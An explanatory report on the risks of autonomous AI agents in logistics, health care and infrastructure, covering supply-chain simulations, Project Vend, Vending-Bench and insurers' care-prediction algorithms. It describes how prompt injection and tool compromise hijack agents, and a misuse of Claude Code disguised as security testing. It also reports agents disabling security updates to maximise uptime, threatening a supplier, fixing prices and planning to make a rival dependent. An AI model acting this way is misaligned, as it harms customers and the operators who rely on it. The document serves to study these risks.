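# Risks of autonomous AI agents in logistics, health care and infrastructure: failure, misuse and concentrated control

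## What the agents do, how they can cause harm, and how infrastructure is kept safe

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out actions through tools without a person approving each step. The tools are ordinary programs and accounts, such as an email inbox, a payment system or a hospital's appointment book. Companies now use agents to price and book freight, to talk patients through the days before a procedure and to run data centres more efficiently. These uses all involve critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. Power grids and water works are also critical infrastructure, and engineers had automated much of both long before AI agents existed.

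### Agents and older kinds of automation

A hospital storeroom could use several kinds of software to keep saline in stock. A forecasting model might estimate that the wards will use 400 bags next week. An optimisation solver uses that estimate, along with prices and delivery times, to compute the cheapest order that keeps the shelves full. A person or another program then has to place the order. A fixed control rule can reorder by itself, but only as a programmer specified in advance, for example 300 bags whenever stock drops below 200. An agent gets only the goal, "keep the wards supplied", and works out the steps as it goes. It may read a supplier's email about a delay, check the forecast, run the solver and order from another supplier.

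An AI agent selects its own steps. Acting without human approval is not enough to make a system an agent, since a thermostat does that too. Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with US, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies lists the ability to accomplish "underspecified objectives" among the features that distinguish agents from plain language models (programs that generate text in reply to a prompt). The freight company DHL similarly distinguishes AI analytics, which forecast and recommend, from agentic AI, which plans, decides and executes, according to Logistics Update Africa's *DHL identifies AI, workforce trends shaping logistics*.

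One system often contains several of these. In a slide deck, C.H. Robinson (2026), the biggest freight broker in the United States, describes an agent that receives a customer's email, runs the company's pricing engine and emails back a quote. If the quote is wrong, the agent may have misread the email, or the older pricing engine may have made the error.

### What the software may do alone

Freight has gone furthest in using autonomous agents, at least by the companies' own account. C.H. Robinson runs the entire transport operation of some customers, a service known as fourth-party logistics, or 4PL. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *C.H. Robinson’s AI Technology to Autonomously Handle 4PL Shipments* reports that the software handles 92% of those shipments autonomously, from creating the order through routing and delivery problems to paying the carrier. Jordan Kass, who heads that division,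 gave the same figure in FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step*, and the company quotes him as saying that the system will "heal itself when something breaks" before any person notices. A second program studies the results and adapts the logic for later decisions. His examples of its output are modest, such as a suggestion that a customer might merge three part-loads a week into one full truck.

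The 92% figure calls for some caution because it comes from the company itself, Kass gave no error rate with it, and C.H. Robinson's *Smarter, faster, better with every delivery* uses the same figure for "improved outcomes", which is a different quantity. The slides also use "human in the loop" loosely. Strictly, the term means that a person must approve an action before it takes effect, but in the slides the agent sends quotes by itself and an account team gives feedback to refine them. Customs work seems closer to the strict sense. According to an October 2026 C.H. Robinson release, agents sort and read the documents while the company's customs brokers concentrate on validation and compliance.

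Agents' permissions vary more in health care. The software vendor Luma Health (2026) describes agents that call or text patients before a colonoscopy, follow the hospital's protocol, answer routine questions and pass anything clinical to a nurse. Two US providers use them, and at one, Mile Bluff Medical Center, half the patients got ready without a phone call from staff. The agent has to recognise a clinical question however the patient words it, because a question it misses never reaches the nurse. Amazon's Health AI agent has wider permissions. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, writes in an HSToday opinion piece, *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, that it may interpret lab results, manage appointments and support prescriptions for over 200 million Prime members, without a clinician in every routine exchange. She does not say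 what "support" covers.

Many AI tools in hospitals are not agents. KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026) describes a model that scans records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and another that predicts patient numbers over two weeks. Both models give information to staff, who then act on it.

Uses in power, water and computing infrastructure are less well documented. Ewbank's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google agent that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources by writing and testing code. The data centres then run the finished code, so the agent need not control them from minute to minute. Ewbank also writes that AI systems manage energy distribution and factory controls, but she names no operator.

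### Three routes to harm

The first route to harm is failure, which can start from a wrong objective, a plain error, or an interaction between parts that each seem to work. As an example of a wrong objective, the Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they force reboots. Monitoring only uptime would not reveal the problem. Errors can be as simple as confusing Shanghai's two ports. C.H. Robinson's pricing agents have to work out which one a shipper means, and a wrong guess gives a wrong price because one involves a longer haul and a toll. Language models also invent plausible facts, which is known as hallucination. To illustrate interaction, the Directorate describes a hypothetical group of agents that keep handing each other unclear subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then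 invent outputs, and others accept them as true. This could happen in a chain like C.H. Robinson's, where a single shipping task in ocean or air freight can already take more than a dozen agents.

Misuse, the second route, takes two different forms. In one, an outsider hijacks somebody else's agent. Prompt injection, the hijacking method specific to language models, places text in an agent's input that makes it follow the outsider's instructions. It works because the model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text, with no reliable marker to separate them. An attacker can therefore send such text by email to an agent that reads a company's messages. Hijackers can also come in through the agent's tools. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises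 one minor tool in its workflow can approve payments while the logs show normal activity by a trusted account.

Software can also cause harm when it works as its makers intended but is used by someone with bad aims. HSToday describes a September 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, against about 30 organisations. The group passed the work off as legitimate security testing. Misuse by an agent's owner can be less obvious. For example, a pricing agent that identifies shippers in a hurry to serve them faster can also use that information to charge them more.

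Concentration of control is the third route to harm, and it requires no failure or break-in. C.H. Robinson says it manages 37 million shipments a year and has 75,000 customers. It promises that users of its new system will have no workflows to manage and no dashboards to monitor, and Kass told FreightWaves that what comes out of it is "incredibly sticky". A shipper that has let its own planners go cannot easily leave the supplier or check its work, and the supplier can then raise prices, change terms or stop the service.

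That is an inference from sales material. Shippers depended on brokers before there were agents, and a large market share is not in itself an abuse. But the dependence probably deepens over time, because the customer's staff lose practice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, warns that plant operators can lose manual skills in the same way. Official classifications of AI risk can miss control gained through such dependence. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2024 framework, as Ewbank reports it, has categories for attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design and implementation, but none for control by a supplier whose software works well.

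### One map, two uses

A capability is dual-use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Suppose a water utility runs a program that contacts every device on its network and records its make, its software version and the other devices it exchanges data with. Engineers use this map to find controllers that need an update, but an intruder could use it to find those same controllers and work out which machine to take over to reach them. CISA describes network diagrams and asset inventories as "highly valuable to cyber adversaries".

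A utility cannot protect its network without knowing what is on it, so the ability to map networks has to stay. But a request to map a network does not reliably reveal its purpose. The group that used Claude Code had it map networks, for example, and a genuine tester would have asked for much the same thing. A utility can control who may run the mapping program and who can read the result.

### What scale changes

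A clerk who makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions is excellent. At the same error rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day makes 100 errors a day, or 36,500 a year.

A million tasks a day is high for present freight agents but plausible. Fortune (2026) reports that C.H. Robinson's agents carried out millions of shipping tasks over a year, which suggests thousands or tens of thousands a day. The company handles 37 million shipments a year, or about 100,000 a day, and C.H. Robinson (2026) lists some ten steps in a shipment that its AI supports, including pricing, appointments, tracking and invoicing. If agents handled all of those steps for every shipment, they would carry out about a million tasks a day. The United Arab Emirates has also announced that agents will run half of its public sector, according to Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026).

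How much 100 errors matter depends on what they are and whether they happen together. A correction desk can handle 100 scattered wrong invoices, but it may not cope with a common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once because of a shared cause, such as a common supplier or model. Suppose three checkers each miss one fault in 10,000. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss the same fault is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. If the three are copies of one model and miss the same faults, the probability is close to 10⁻⁴, so the second and third checkers add almost nothing.

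Copies of the same model do not always behave alike. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that identical prompts can lead to different actions. This randomness stops copies from sharing some errors, but it does not fill gaps in what the model learned. The Directorate suggests having redundant agents check each other's outputs, which is a much stronger safeguard when the agents run on different models.

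### Office systems and physical plant

Engineers separate information technology (IT), the office computers and networks that handle business data, from operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. An IT failure can cost a firm its records or its money. An OT failure can leave a valve open. The Purdue model, a widely accepted scheme for industrial networks, orders equipment by its distance from the physical process:

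- Level 0 consists of the field devices, the sensors and actuators that touch the process itself.
- Level 1 holds the local controllers, small industrial computers that read the sensors and switch a pump or a breaker.
- Level 2 supervises one process or production line, and its screens let operators watch and send commands.
- Level 3 supervises a whole site and stores its operating history.
- Level 4 contains the business systems that plan and account for the site's work.
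- Level 5 is the company-wide network, with its email and its links to the outside.

CISA says predictive models are typically found at levels 0 to 3 and language models at the business levels, 4 and 5, which it treats together. An agent at the business levels can still affect the machinery, for instance by issuing a mistaken maintenance order that takes a working pump out of service.

### The vocabulary of assurance

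Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety or security before and during use. In a water tank, for example, a controller starts and stops the pump that fills the tank, and a separate float switch cuts power to the pump if the water rises too high. The switch provides functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system acting correctly when needed. Engineers use safety integrity levels to grade how dependable such a function must be. The operator's safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It might argue that the tank will not overflow because the switch has its own sensor, passed its tests and is inspected every year. If the switch and the controller relied on the same sensor, a single fault could disable both, and the argument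 would no longer hold.

Suppose an agent now sets the pumping schedule to save electricity. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires, so the agent may read the water level and set start times, but it cannot change the safety settings or open the billing system. A guardrail is a fixed limit, outside the model, on the actions an agent can take, though the Directorate also uses the word for learned filters. For example, a few lines of ordinary code could reject any command to pump once the water passes a set height, whatever reason the agent gave. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to pump above that height is not a guardrail in this sense, because an error or a prompt injection can defeat it. A human in the loop would approve each schedule before it took effect, which is practical if the agent produces one schedule a day but not if it produces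 one a second.

The operator would have to revisit the safety case, at least to check whether more frequent starts wear out the pump. Most of the old argument would still hold, though, because it never depended on the controller being right.

### Why the cases include older automation

The cases that follow involve both language-model agents and older automation, such as the automatic controllers in the 2025 Iberian blackout and the scoring algorithms that have influenced which care insurers pay for. The older cases are useful because the software ran on real grids and affected real patients, often at a scale or speed that left people little chance to examine each decision, and because investigators and courts have since looked into the results. Agents have a much shorter record, and a good part of it comes from their vendors. When the harm in an older case came from many units responding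 alike or from staff deferring to a score, it did not depend on the software's inner workings, so an agent in the same position could cause it again. However, the older cases cannot show how often a language model misreads an instruction or how easily an outsider can redirect it.

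## Language-model agents running a simulated supply chain

A simulation lets researchers replay one business situation many times and see how much an agent's decisions vary. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, using a chain of four firms, each run by a language-model agent that placed its orders. The best agents had far lower average costs than teams of students. But repeated runs under identical conditions gave very different results, and the differences grew from one firm to the next.

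### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

The simulation is the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer buys beer from a wholesaler, who buys from a distributor, who buys from a factory. Each week, every player decides only how many cases to order from its supplier. The players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the delivery takes two more. Each firm pays 50 cents a week for every case in stock and a dollar a week for every case it owes but cannot deliver. All the players aim to keep the whole chain's costs low.

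The delays make this hard. Suppose customers have been buying 4 cases a week and start buying 8. Goods take three weeks to arrive, so the retailer used to need 12 cases on order at any time and now needs 24. It orders 20 cases, 8 to cover the week's sales and 12 to make up the shortfall. The wholesaler sees only that orders have jumped from 4 to 20. If it takes 20 as the new normal, it needs 60 cases on order where it used to need 12, so it asks the distributor for 20 + 48 = 68. A doubling of customer purchases has made the wholesaler's order 17 times as large. When the retailer goes back to ordering 8, the wholesaler is left with far more beer than it needs.

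This growth in order swings up the chain is called the bullwhip effect. Researchers measure it by dividing the variance of a firm's weekly orders (the average squared distance from their mean) by the variance of its customer's orders. A ratio above 1 means the swings are growing.

People often make the bullwhip effect worse by forgetting what they have already ordered. The retailer in the example might order the missing 12 cases again a week later because none have arrived. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue ran experiments in 2006 that removed the usual commercial causes, such as price changes, and the effect persisted. They attributed this partly to players giving too little weight to goods on the way. Letting players see each other's stock reduced the effect but did not end it, according to the summary in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

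### Average costs and worst games

Long and colleagues put an agent in each of the four seats and ran the game 30 times for each model, with the same rules, prompt and customers. Each agent was given its firm's stock level, backlog, latest delivery and incoming order, and replied with the number of cases to order. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in 12 groups.

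Their headline result, a cost up to 80% below the students', comes from a 20-week version of the game in which the lowest-cost agents averaged $652 and the students $3,207. Those agents were helped by a budget limit and live figures on customer demand. The main text names their model as Qwen-3 4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the appendix labels the same results Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.

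A few very costly games raise the students' average. Compared with the median student team, which spent $1,735, the agents saved 62%. The best team spent $696, close to the agents' average. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, ran up costs of $2,142 without help, a third below the students' mean, but seven of the 11 teams in the comparison spent less.

The reliability study used a 25-week game. The agents in this table had no help. The students' row is calculated from the six team results that Long and colleagues report.

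| Who placed the orders | Mean cost ($) | Worst game ($) | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Student teams | 6,239 | 14,755 | 90% |

The worst GPT-5 mini game cost more than twice that model's average. Long and colleagues write that variation ranged from 26% to 45% of the mean, but their table lists 52% for Llama, and Llama's mean and standard deviation confirm that figure. The student average they report, $6,739, does not match the six results.

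The students were even less consistent than the agents, and the table leaves out one team that spent almost $80,000. But the differences among students are between different people, while the differences within each agent row are between runs of the same model. A firm can find out which of its planners are good and rely on them, but it cannot tell in advance which runs of a model will be good.

A consistent model can still perform poorly. In the shorter game, the older GPT-4o mini had the lowest variation of any model, 13%, but its costs were more than twice the students'. Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

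### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues compared each firm's order in week 15 across the 30 runs to see where the variation came from. The Qwen retailer ordered almost the same amount every time. The wholesaler's orders varied more, and those of the distributor and factory varied most. The differences between runs also grew over the weeks, because an early difference of a few cases changes the stock and backlog on which a firm bases its next order.

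They call this growth, up the chain and over time, agent bullwhip. Between neighbouring firms they measure it with the ratio

Ψₖ(t) = Varᵣ[qₖ(t)] / Varᵣ[qₖ₋₁(t)]

where qₖ(t) is the order that firm k places in week t, firm k−1 is its customer, and the small r marks a variance across runs. Suppose the ratio is 2 at each of the three steps from retailer to factory. The factory's variance is then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the retailer's. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so if the retailer's orders typically stray one case from their average, the factory's stray about 2.8.

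A supply chain can have a severe ordinary bullwhip without any agent bullwhip. If every firm followed a fixed reorder rule, the factory's orders might swing widely from week to week, but the swings would be identical in every run, so a planner could study the pattern and correct it.

With real customers, demand varies too. Long and colleagues therefore split the total variance of an order q into two parts, using a standard identity in which D stands for the pattern of customer demand:

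Var(q) = Var[E(q | D)] + E[Var(q | D)]

The first term, the demand-driven part, measures how far the average order shifts when customer demand changes. The second, the decision-driven part, measures the spread that remains among runs with the same demand. Suppose a factory orders an average of 10 cases when demand is low and 14 when it is high, and the two are equally likely. Each average is 2 cases from the overall mean of 12, so the demand-driven part is 2² = 4. If orders have a standard deviation of 3 cases among runs with the same demand, the decision-driven part is 3² = 9. The total variance is 13, and 9 of it would remain even if customer demand were known perfectly.

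In one experiment, customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, yet orders became more variable further up the chain and over time.

The paper's appendix has a mathematical model of how this can happen. Each firm forecasts the orders it will receive, sets a stock target at a multiple θ of the forecast, and orders whatever it lacks. The agent's inconsistency enters as a random error in the target. If the error is one case, the firm orders one too many this week and, other things being equal, one too few the next, so the error's variance appears twice in the orders. Each firm further up then multiplies that variance by at least

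Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

where λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the newest order. With θ = 3, a usual choice for a two-week delivery time, and a cautious λ of 0.1, Γ is about 1.7. If all four firms make errors of the same size, the factory's decision-driven variance is at least ten times the retailer's. The model allows negative orders and assumes that the firms' errors are independent, which may not hold for four copies of one language model. It explains why small inconsistencies can grow, but it cannot predict how much they will grow in a real chain.

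### Why voting did not help

A common remedy for an erratic model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 samples per order and then with 100. The runs still differed widely, and using the median answer instead gave similar results.

The paper concludes that the model has no sound policy for managing stock. The model overreacts to backlogs and overlooks goods already on the way, and it makes the same mistakes across a hundred samples.

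That cannot be the whole explanation, because an agent that made the same mistake every time would run up high costs, but its runs would match. Some randomness must remain after the vote, and the appendix explains that any such variation still enters the supply chain and grows there. Quite a lot could remain in weeks when two answers are about equally likely. If a model answers "10 cases" half the time and "40 cases" the other half, the winner among 100 samples is close to a coin toss.

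### A budget cap, and what the agents are told

A cap on spending worked much better. Each agent had a fixed budget, set in the later experiments at twice the total customer demand, and could not order beyond it. In the 20-week game, this guardrail cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen's costs were already low and fell by only 3%. Over 25 weeks, however, the cap cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst game by 45%, and reduced the variation in its costs from 26% to 12%.

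The cap helps because the most expensive mistake in the game is a panic order. An agent that has run out of stock orders far too much, and its supplier mistakes the order for real demand. The cap blocks the largest of these orders but not smaller misjudgements, and Llama's variation fell only from 46% to 37%.

Choosing an order limit is also harder outside the game, in which the researchers knew in advance how much customers would buy. If a hospital capped its saline orders at twice normal use, the cap would prevent an agent from ordering far too much, but it would also block the right order in an epidemic that tripled demand. Someone would need the authority to raise the cap quickly. Engineers face a similar trade-off when they limit what a controller may do with physical equipment.

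Long and colleagues also varied the information that the agents received. When all four firms could see what customers were buying that week, costs fell for every model, by 7% to 38%. A five-week history of customer demand, with an analysis of how it had fluctuated, helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the newer models did worse with it than with the current figure alone. Data on stock levels, which had helped Croson and Donohue's human players, often made the bullwhip effect worse among the agents.

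The wording of the goal also affected costs, more than the researchers acknowledge. When they changed the instruction from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which is nearly the same aim, GPT-4o mini's costs fell 44%. They call the effect on advanced models negligible, but their appendix shows costs rising 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen (from $728 to $1,236). An operator who edits an agent's prompt should therefore test the whole system again.

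An instruction that makes sense for one firm can harm the whole supply chain. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran a 24-week Beer Game with agents that had different attitudes to risk. Agents that over-ordered to avoid running out caused the strongest bullwhip effect, and agents that balanced the cost of holding stock against the cost of running out caused the weakest. It would be natural to tell an agent that buys medical supplies never to run out, but if every firm in the chain gave its agent that instruction, the suppliers at the far end would probably face the largest swings in orders.

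### Training the agents together

The largest improvement came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Long and colleagues ran batches of simulated games with Qwen-3 4B, compared the costs, and adjusted the model to make decisions that led to lower costs more likely. All four firms used the same model during training, so it learned from the experience of all four. Afterwards, each firm ran its own copy and saw only its own figures.

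After training, the average cost over 25 weeks fell from $1,585 to $952, the variation in cost from 26% to 13%, and the cost of the worst game from $2,847 to $1,353. The new average was lower than any student team's cost. The model had not simply memorised the test, because it was trained on random demand and tested on the game's standard pattern of 4 cases a week rising to 8. Long and colleagues report that no order in the test reached 100 cases. This is only modestly reassuring, because an order just below 100 would still be about 12 times the 8 cases customers buy in a week.

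They then trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's costs, as independent companies might. Extreme orders remained, and average costs were higher than with no training. They infer that good training needs cost information from the whole chain. Their most successful version complicates this inference, because it also scored each decision by the costs of the firm that made it. It differed more clearly in pooling the experience of all four firms in one model.

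In practice, independent companies would have to share their records and use a common model. A large logistics provider such as C.H. Robinson could arrange this more easily. The supply chain might then run more smoothly, but a fault in the model could affect every company at once, and they would all depend on the model's owner.

### How far the game carries over

The models were small and cheap, and newer ones may well do better. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. But size alone is a poor predictor of performance, since the small Qwen model beat all the others and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B had the highest costs.

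Earlier studies cited by Long and colleagues found that managers and students get similar results in the Beer Game, so using students matters less than leaving a simple reorder rule out of the comparison. Such a rule would take a few lines of code and place the same order in every identical run. Without testing one, nobody can say whether a language model's performance in this task justified its unpredictability.

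The chain is also very simple, with one product, one supplier for each firm and no breakdowns. The game is famous and the prompt names it, so if the models' training data included descriptions of it, their results would be inflated. On the other hand, a real supplier that received an absurd order would probably call to ask about it, which the agents in the simulation could not do. The freight agents now in use mostly quote, book and track shipments rather than decide how much a chain of firms should buy. The study is good evidence that agents' inconsistencies can build up when each one reacts to the last, a danger shared by automatic controllers on a power grid, but it does not estimate how often this happens in business.

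### An agent in charge of a real shop

*Project Vend*, a trial in the spring of 2025, was closer to real trading. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems, let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

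The shop lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent sold them for less than it had paid. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee pointed out that almost all customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

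The agents in the Beer Game received numbers and returned a number, whereas the shopkeeper agent dealt with people who wanted something from it. Persistent asking was enough to get a free tungsten cube, without any prompt injection. Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too ready to agree. The agent did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions to make harmful substances.

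At the end of March, the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another firm to restock the shop. The next morning it wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not determine what caused this or how the agent recovered. The company warns that agents built on similar models could fail together and that the effects could spread. The experiment could not test this because it involved only one shop, and the model it used is now old.

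Close supervision limited the damage. Andon Labs writes in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its network of vending machines was still small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand. A company whose agents make a million decisions a day could not check them this way.

### Price-fixing between agents

Later models have become much better at making money in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs test in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Inc. reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017.

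In another version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Some used the emails to fix prices, agreeing on a price instead of competing. The evidence comes from Andon Labs' posts and press reports based on them. In the July 2026 test, all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed. This lowered its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64 but gave it the lowest price of the three.

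Such agreements often collapsed. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. While a deal lasts, customers pay more, and each machine's owner sees only a healthy profit.

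The tendency seems to differ between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model joined price cartels less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in separate business simulations, the later Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. In an example of the third route to harm, control through dependence, Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, which it described as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

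The instructions probably encouraged this behaviour. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) notes that the prompt told the model to do whatever it took to make money, and that the business was a simulation. A model may treat such a test as a game that allows ruthless play. But models have also fixed prices without being told to collude. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post about a simulated auction, every model tested used the message channel to agree on price floors. Neither kind of simulation shows that agents have fixed prices in a real market.

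A budget cap would not prevent any of this, since the agents were spending sensibly. An owner also cannot count on the model's knowledge of the law. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Blocking messages between competing sellers' agents would be a firmer safeguard. The block would have to be selective, because sharing information can help as well as harm. In the Beer Game, costs fell when suppliers and their customers could all see the same sales figures. The block would also be incomplete, since an agent that can read a rival's posted prices can follow them without sending a message.

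## Algorithms that decide which care is paid for

An owner who looks only at a vending agent's profit will not notice that customers are overpaying. Hospitals and health insurers have had a similar problem for years with much simpler software, which predicts things like a patient's medical costs next year or the days of nursing care the patient will need. Staff use these predictions when deciding what care to offer or pay for. The programs are not agents, because they take no action themselves, but they show what can happen when an organisation predicts the wrong quantity for millions of people or uses a reasonable prediction for the wrong purpose.

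### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex conditions, such as a nurse who coordinates their treatment. They cannot offer it to everyone, so they use software to give each patient a risk score and focus on those with the highest scores. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested one such algorithm that was widely used. Their data covered 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and the rest White, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026).

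They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. If the score measured need, the two groups would have been about equally ill.

This happened because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic and often goes without treatment, so her care costs $7,000. An accurate cost forecast ranks the first woman higher, although the second may need help more. US health systems spend less on Black patients than on White patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm repeatedly ranked Black patients too low.

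Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%. That figure applies if equally sick patients have equal priority, which a particular new formula might not achieve. Medical records also miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so a score based on recorded diagnoses could still underestimate some patients' needs.

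According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), the study covered one algorithm at one hospital, and the researchers warned that the results might not apply elsewhere. They later developed a corrected version that made fairer and more accurate predictions. Slides on the study in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias* put the software's use at 70 million US patients a year, and industry estimates for all such tools are about 200 million.

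The same slides describe the cost predictions as accurate. A more powerful model trained on the same target would therefore have had the same fault, and a developer who checked only its cost forecasts would have missed it. The agent that disables security updates to maximise uptime fails in the same way. In both cases, someone has to measure the outcome that matters separately from the target the software optimises.

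### An average stay as a cut-off

Just over half of the people eligible for Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for those aged 65 and over, have a private version called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer gains when care costs less. The insurer must still cover the same basic services as traditional Medicare. Insurers control spending partly through prior authorisation, which requires a patient's doctor or hospital to get approval before treatment.

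Care after a hospital stay is an obvious place for insurers to save money. In 2022, traditional Medicare paid an average of $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, and $1,907 for 30 days of nursing visits at home. These figures appear in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

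The contractor naviHealth manages such care for several insurers, and its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need it. The software compares the patient with about six million others in a database, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. It estimated that one patient who entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019 would need 16.6 days. NaviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day, the patient's attorney told the Senate subcommittee.

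An estimate like this can be right on average but wrong for many patients. Suppose three similar people need 10, 15 and 25 days of care, an average of 16.7. If the insurer stops paying for everyone after day 17, the third patient loses eight days of necessary care. The recorded stays are then 10, 15 and 17 days, an average of 14. A model trained on those records would predict shorter stays for the next patients, although their needs had not changed. Whether this happens depends on how the developer updates the model.

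UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary bought naviHealth in 2020, says that nH Predict helps staff plan care and does not decide coverage. The company's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the procedure. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, work with patients and facilities, and they may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, reviews the patient's records and decides.

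### What the denial rates can show

The Senate staff found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, initially refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all kinds of care hardly changed, going from 7.3% to 7.6%. The rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The staff found no sign that patients' need for such care had fallen.

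These figures do not establish that nH Predict caused the increase. They cover requests for admission, whereas nH Predict's best-documented use is estimating how long a stay should last. However, an internal presentation from 2022 described a coordinator using the software to find the best placement for a hospital patient. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. When NaviHealth took over these requests, different people also began handling them, which could have raised the refusal rate even without an algorithm.

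UnitedHealthcare also refuses many requests for care in facilities where naviHealth does not use nH Predict. One example is inpatient rehabilitation, which offers more intensive therapy than a skilled nursing facility. According to a July 2026 letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the company refused 66% of those requests in June 2024, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers.

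Refusing to pay for care does not always harm the patient. Some studies cited by the Senate staff found that Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving hospital and had similar or better outcomes than other patients, such as fewer returns to hospital. But most such research uses data from 2018 or earlier, before refusals increased.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a November 2023 lawsuit that accuses UnitedHealth of using the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors.

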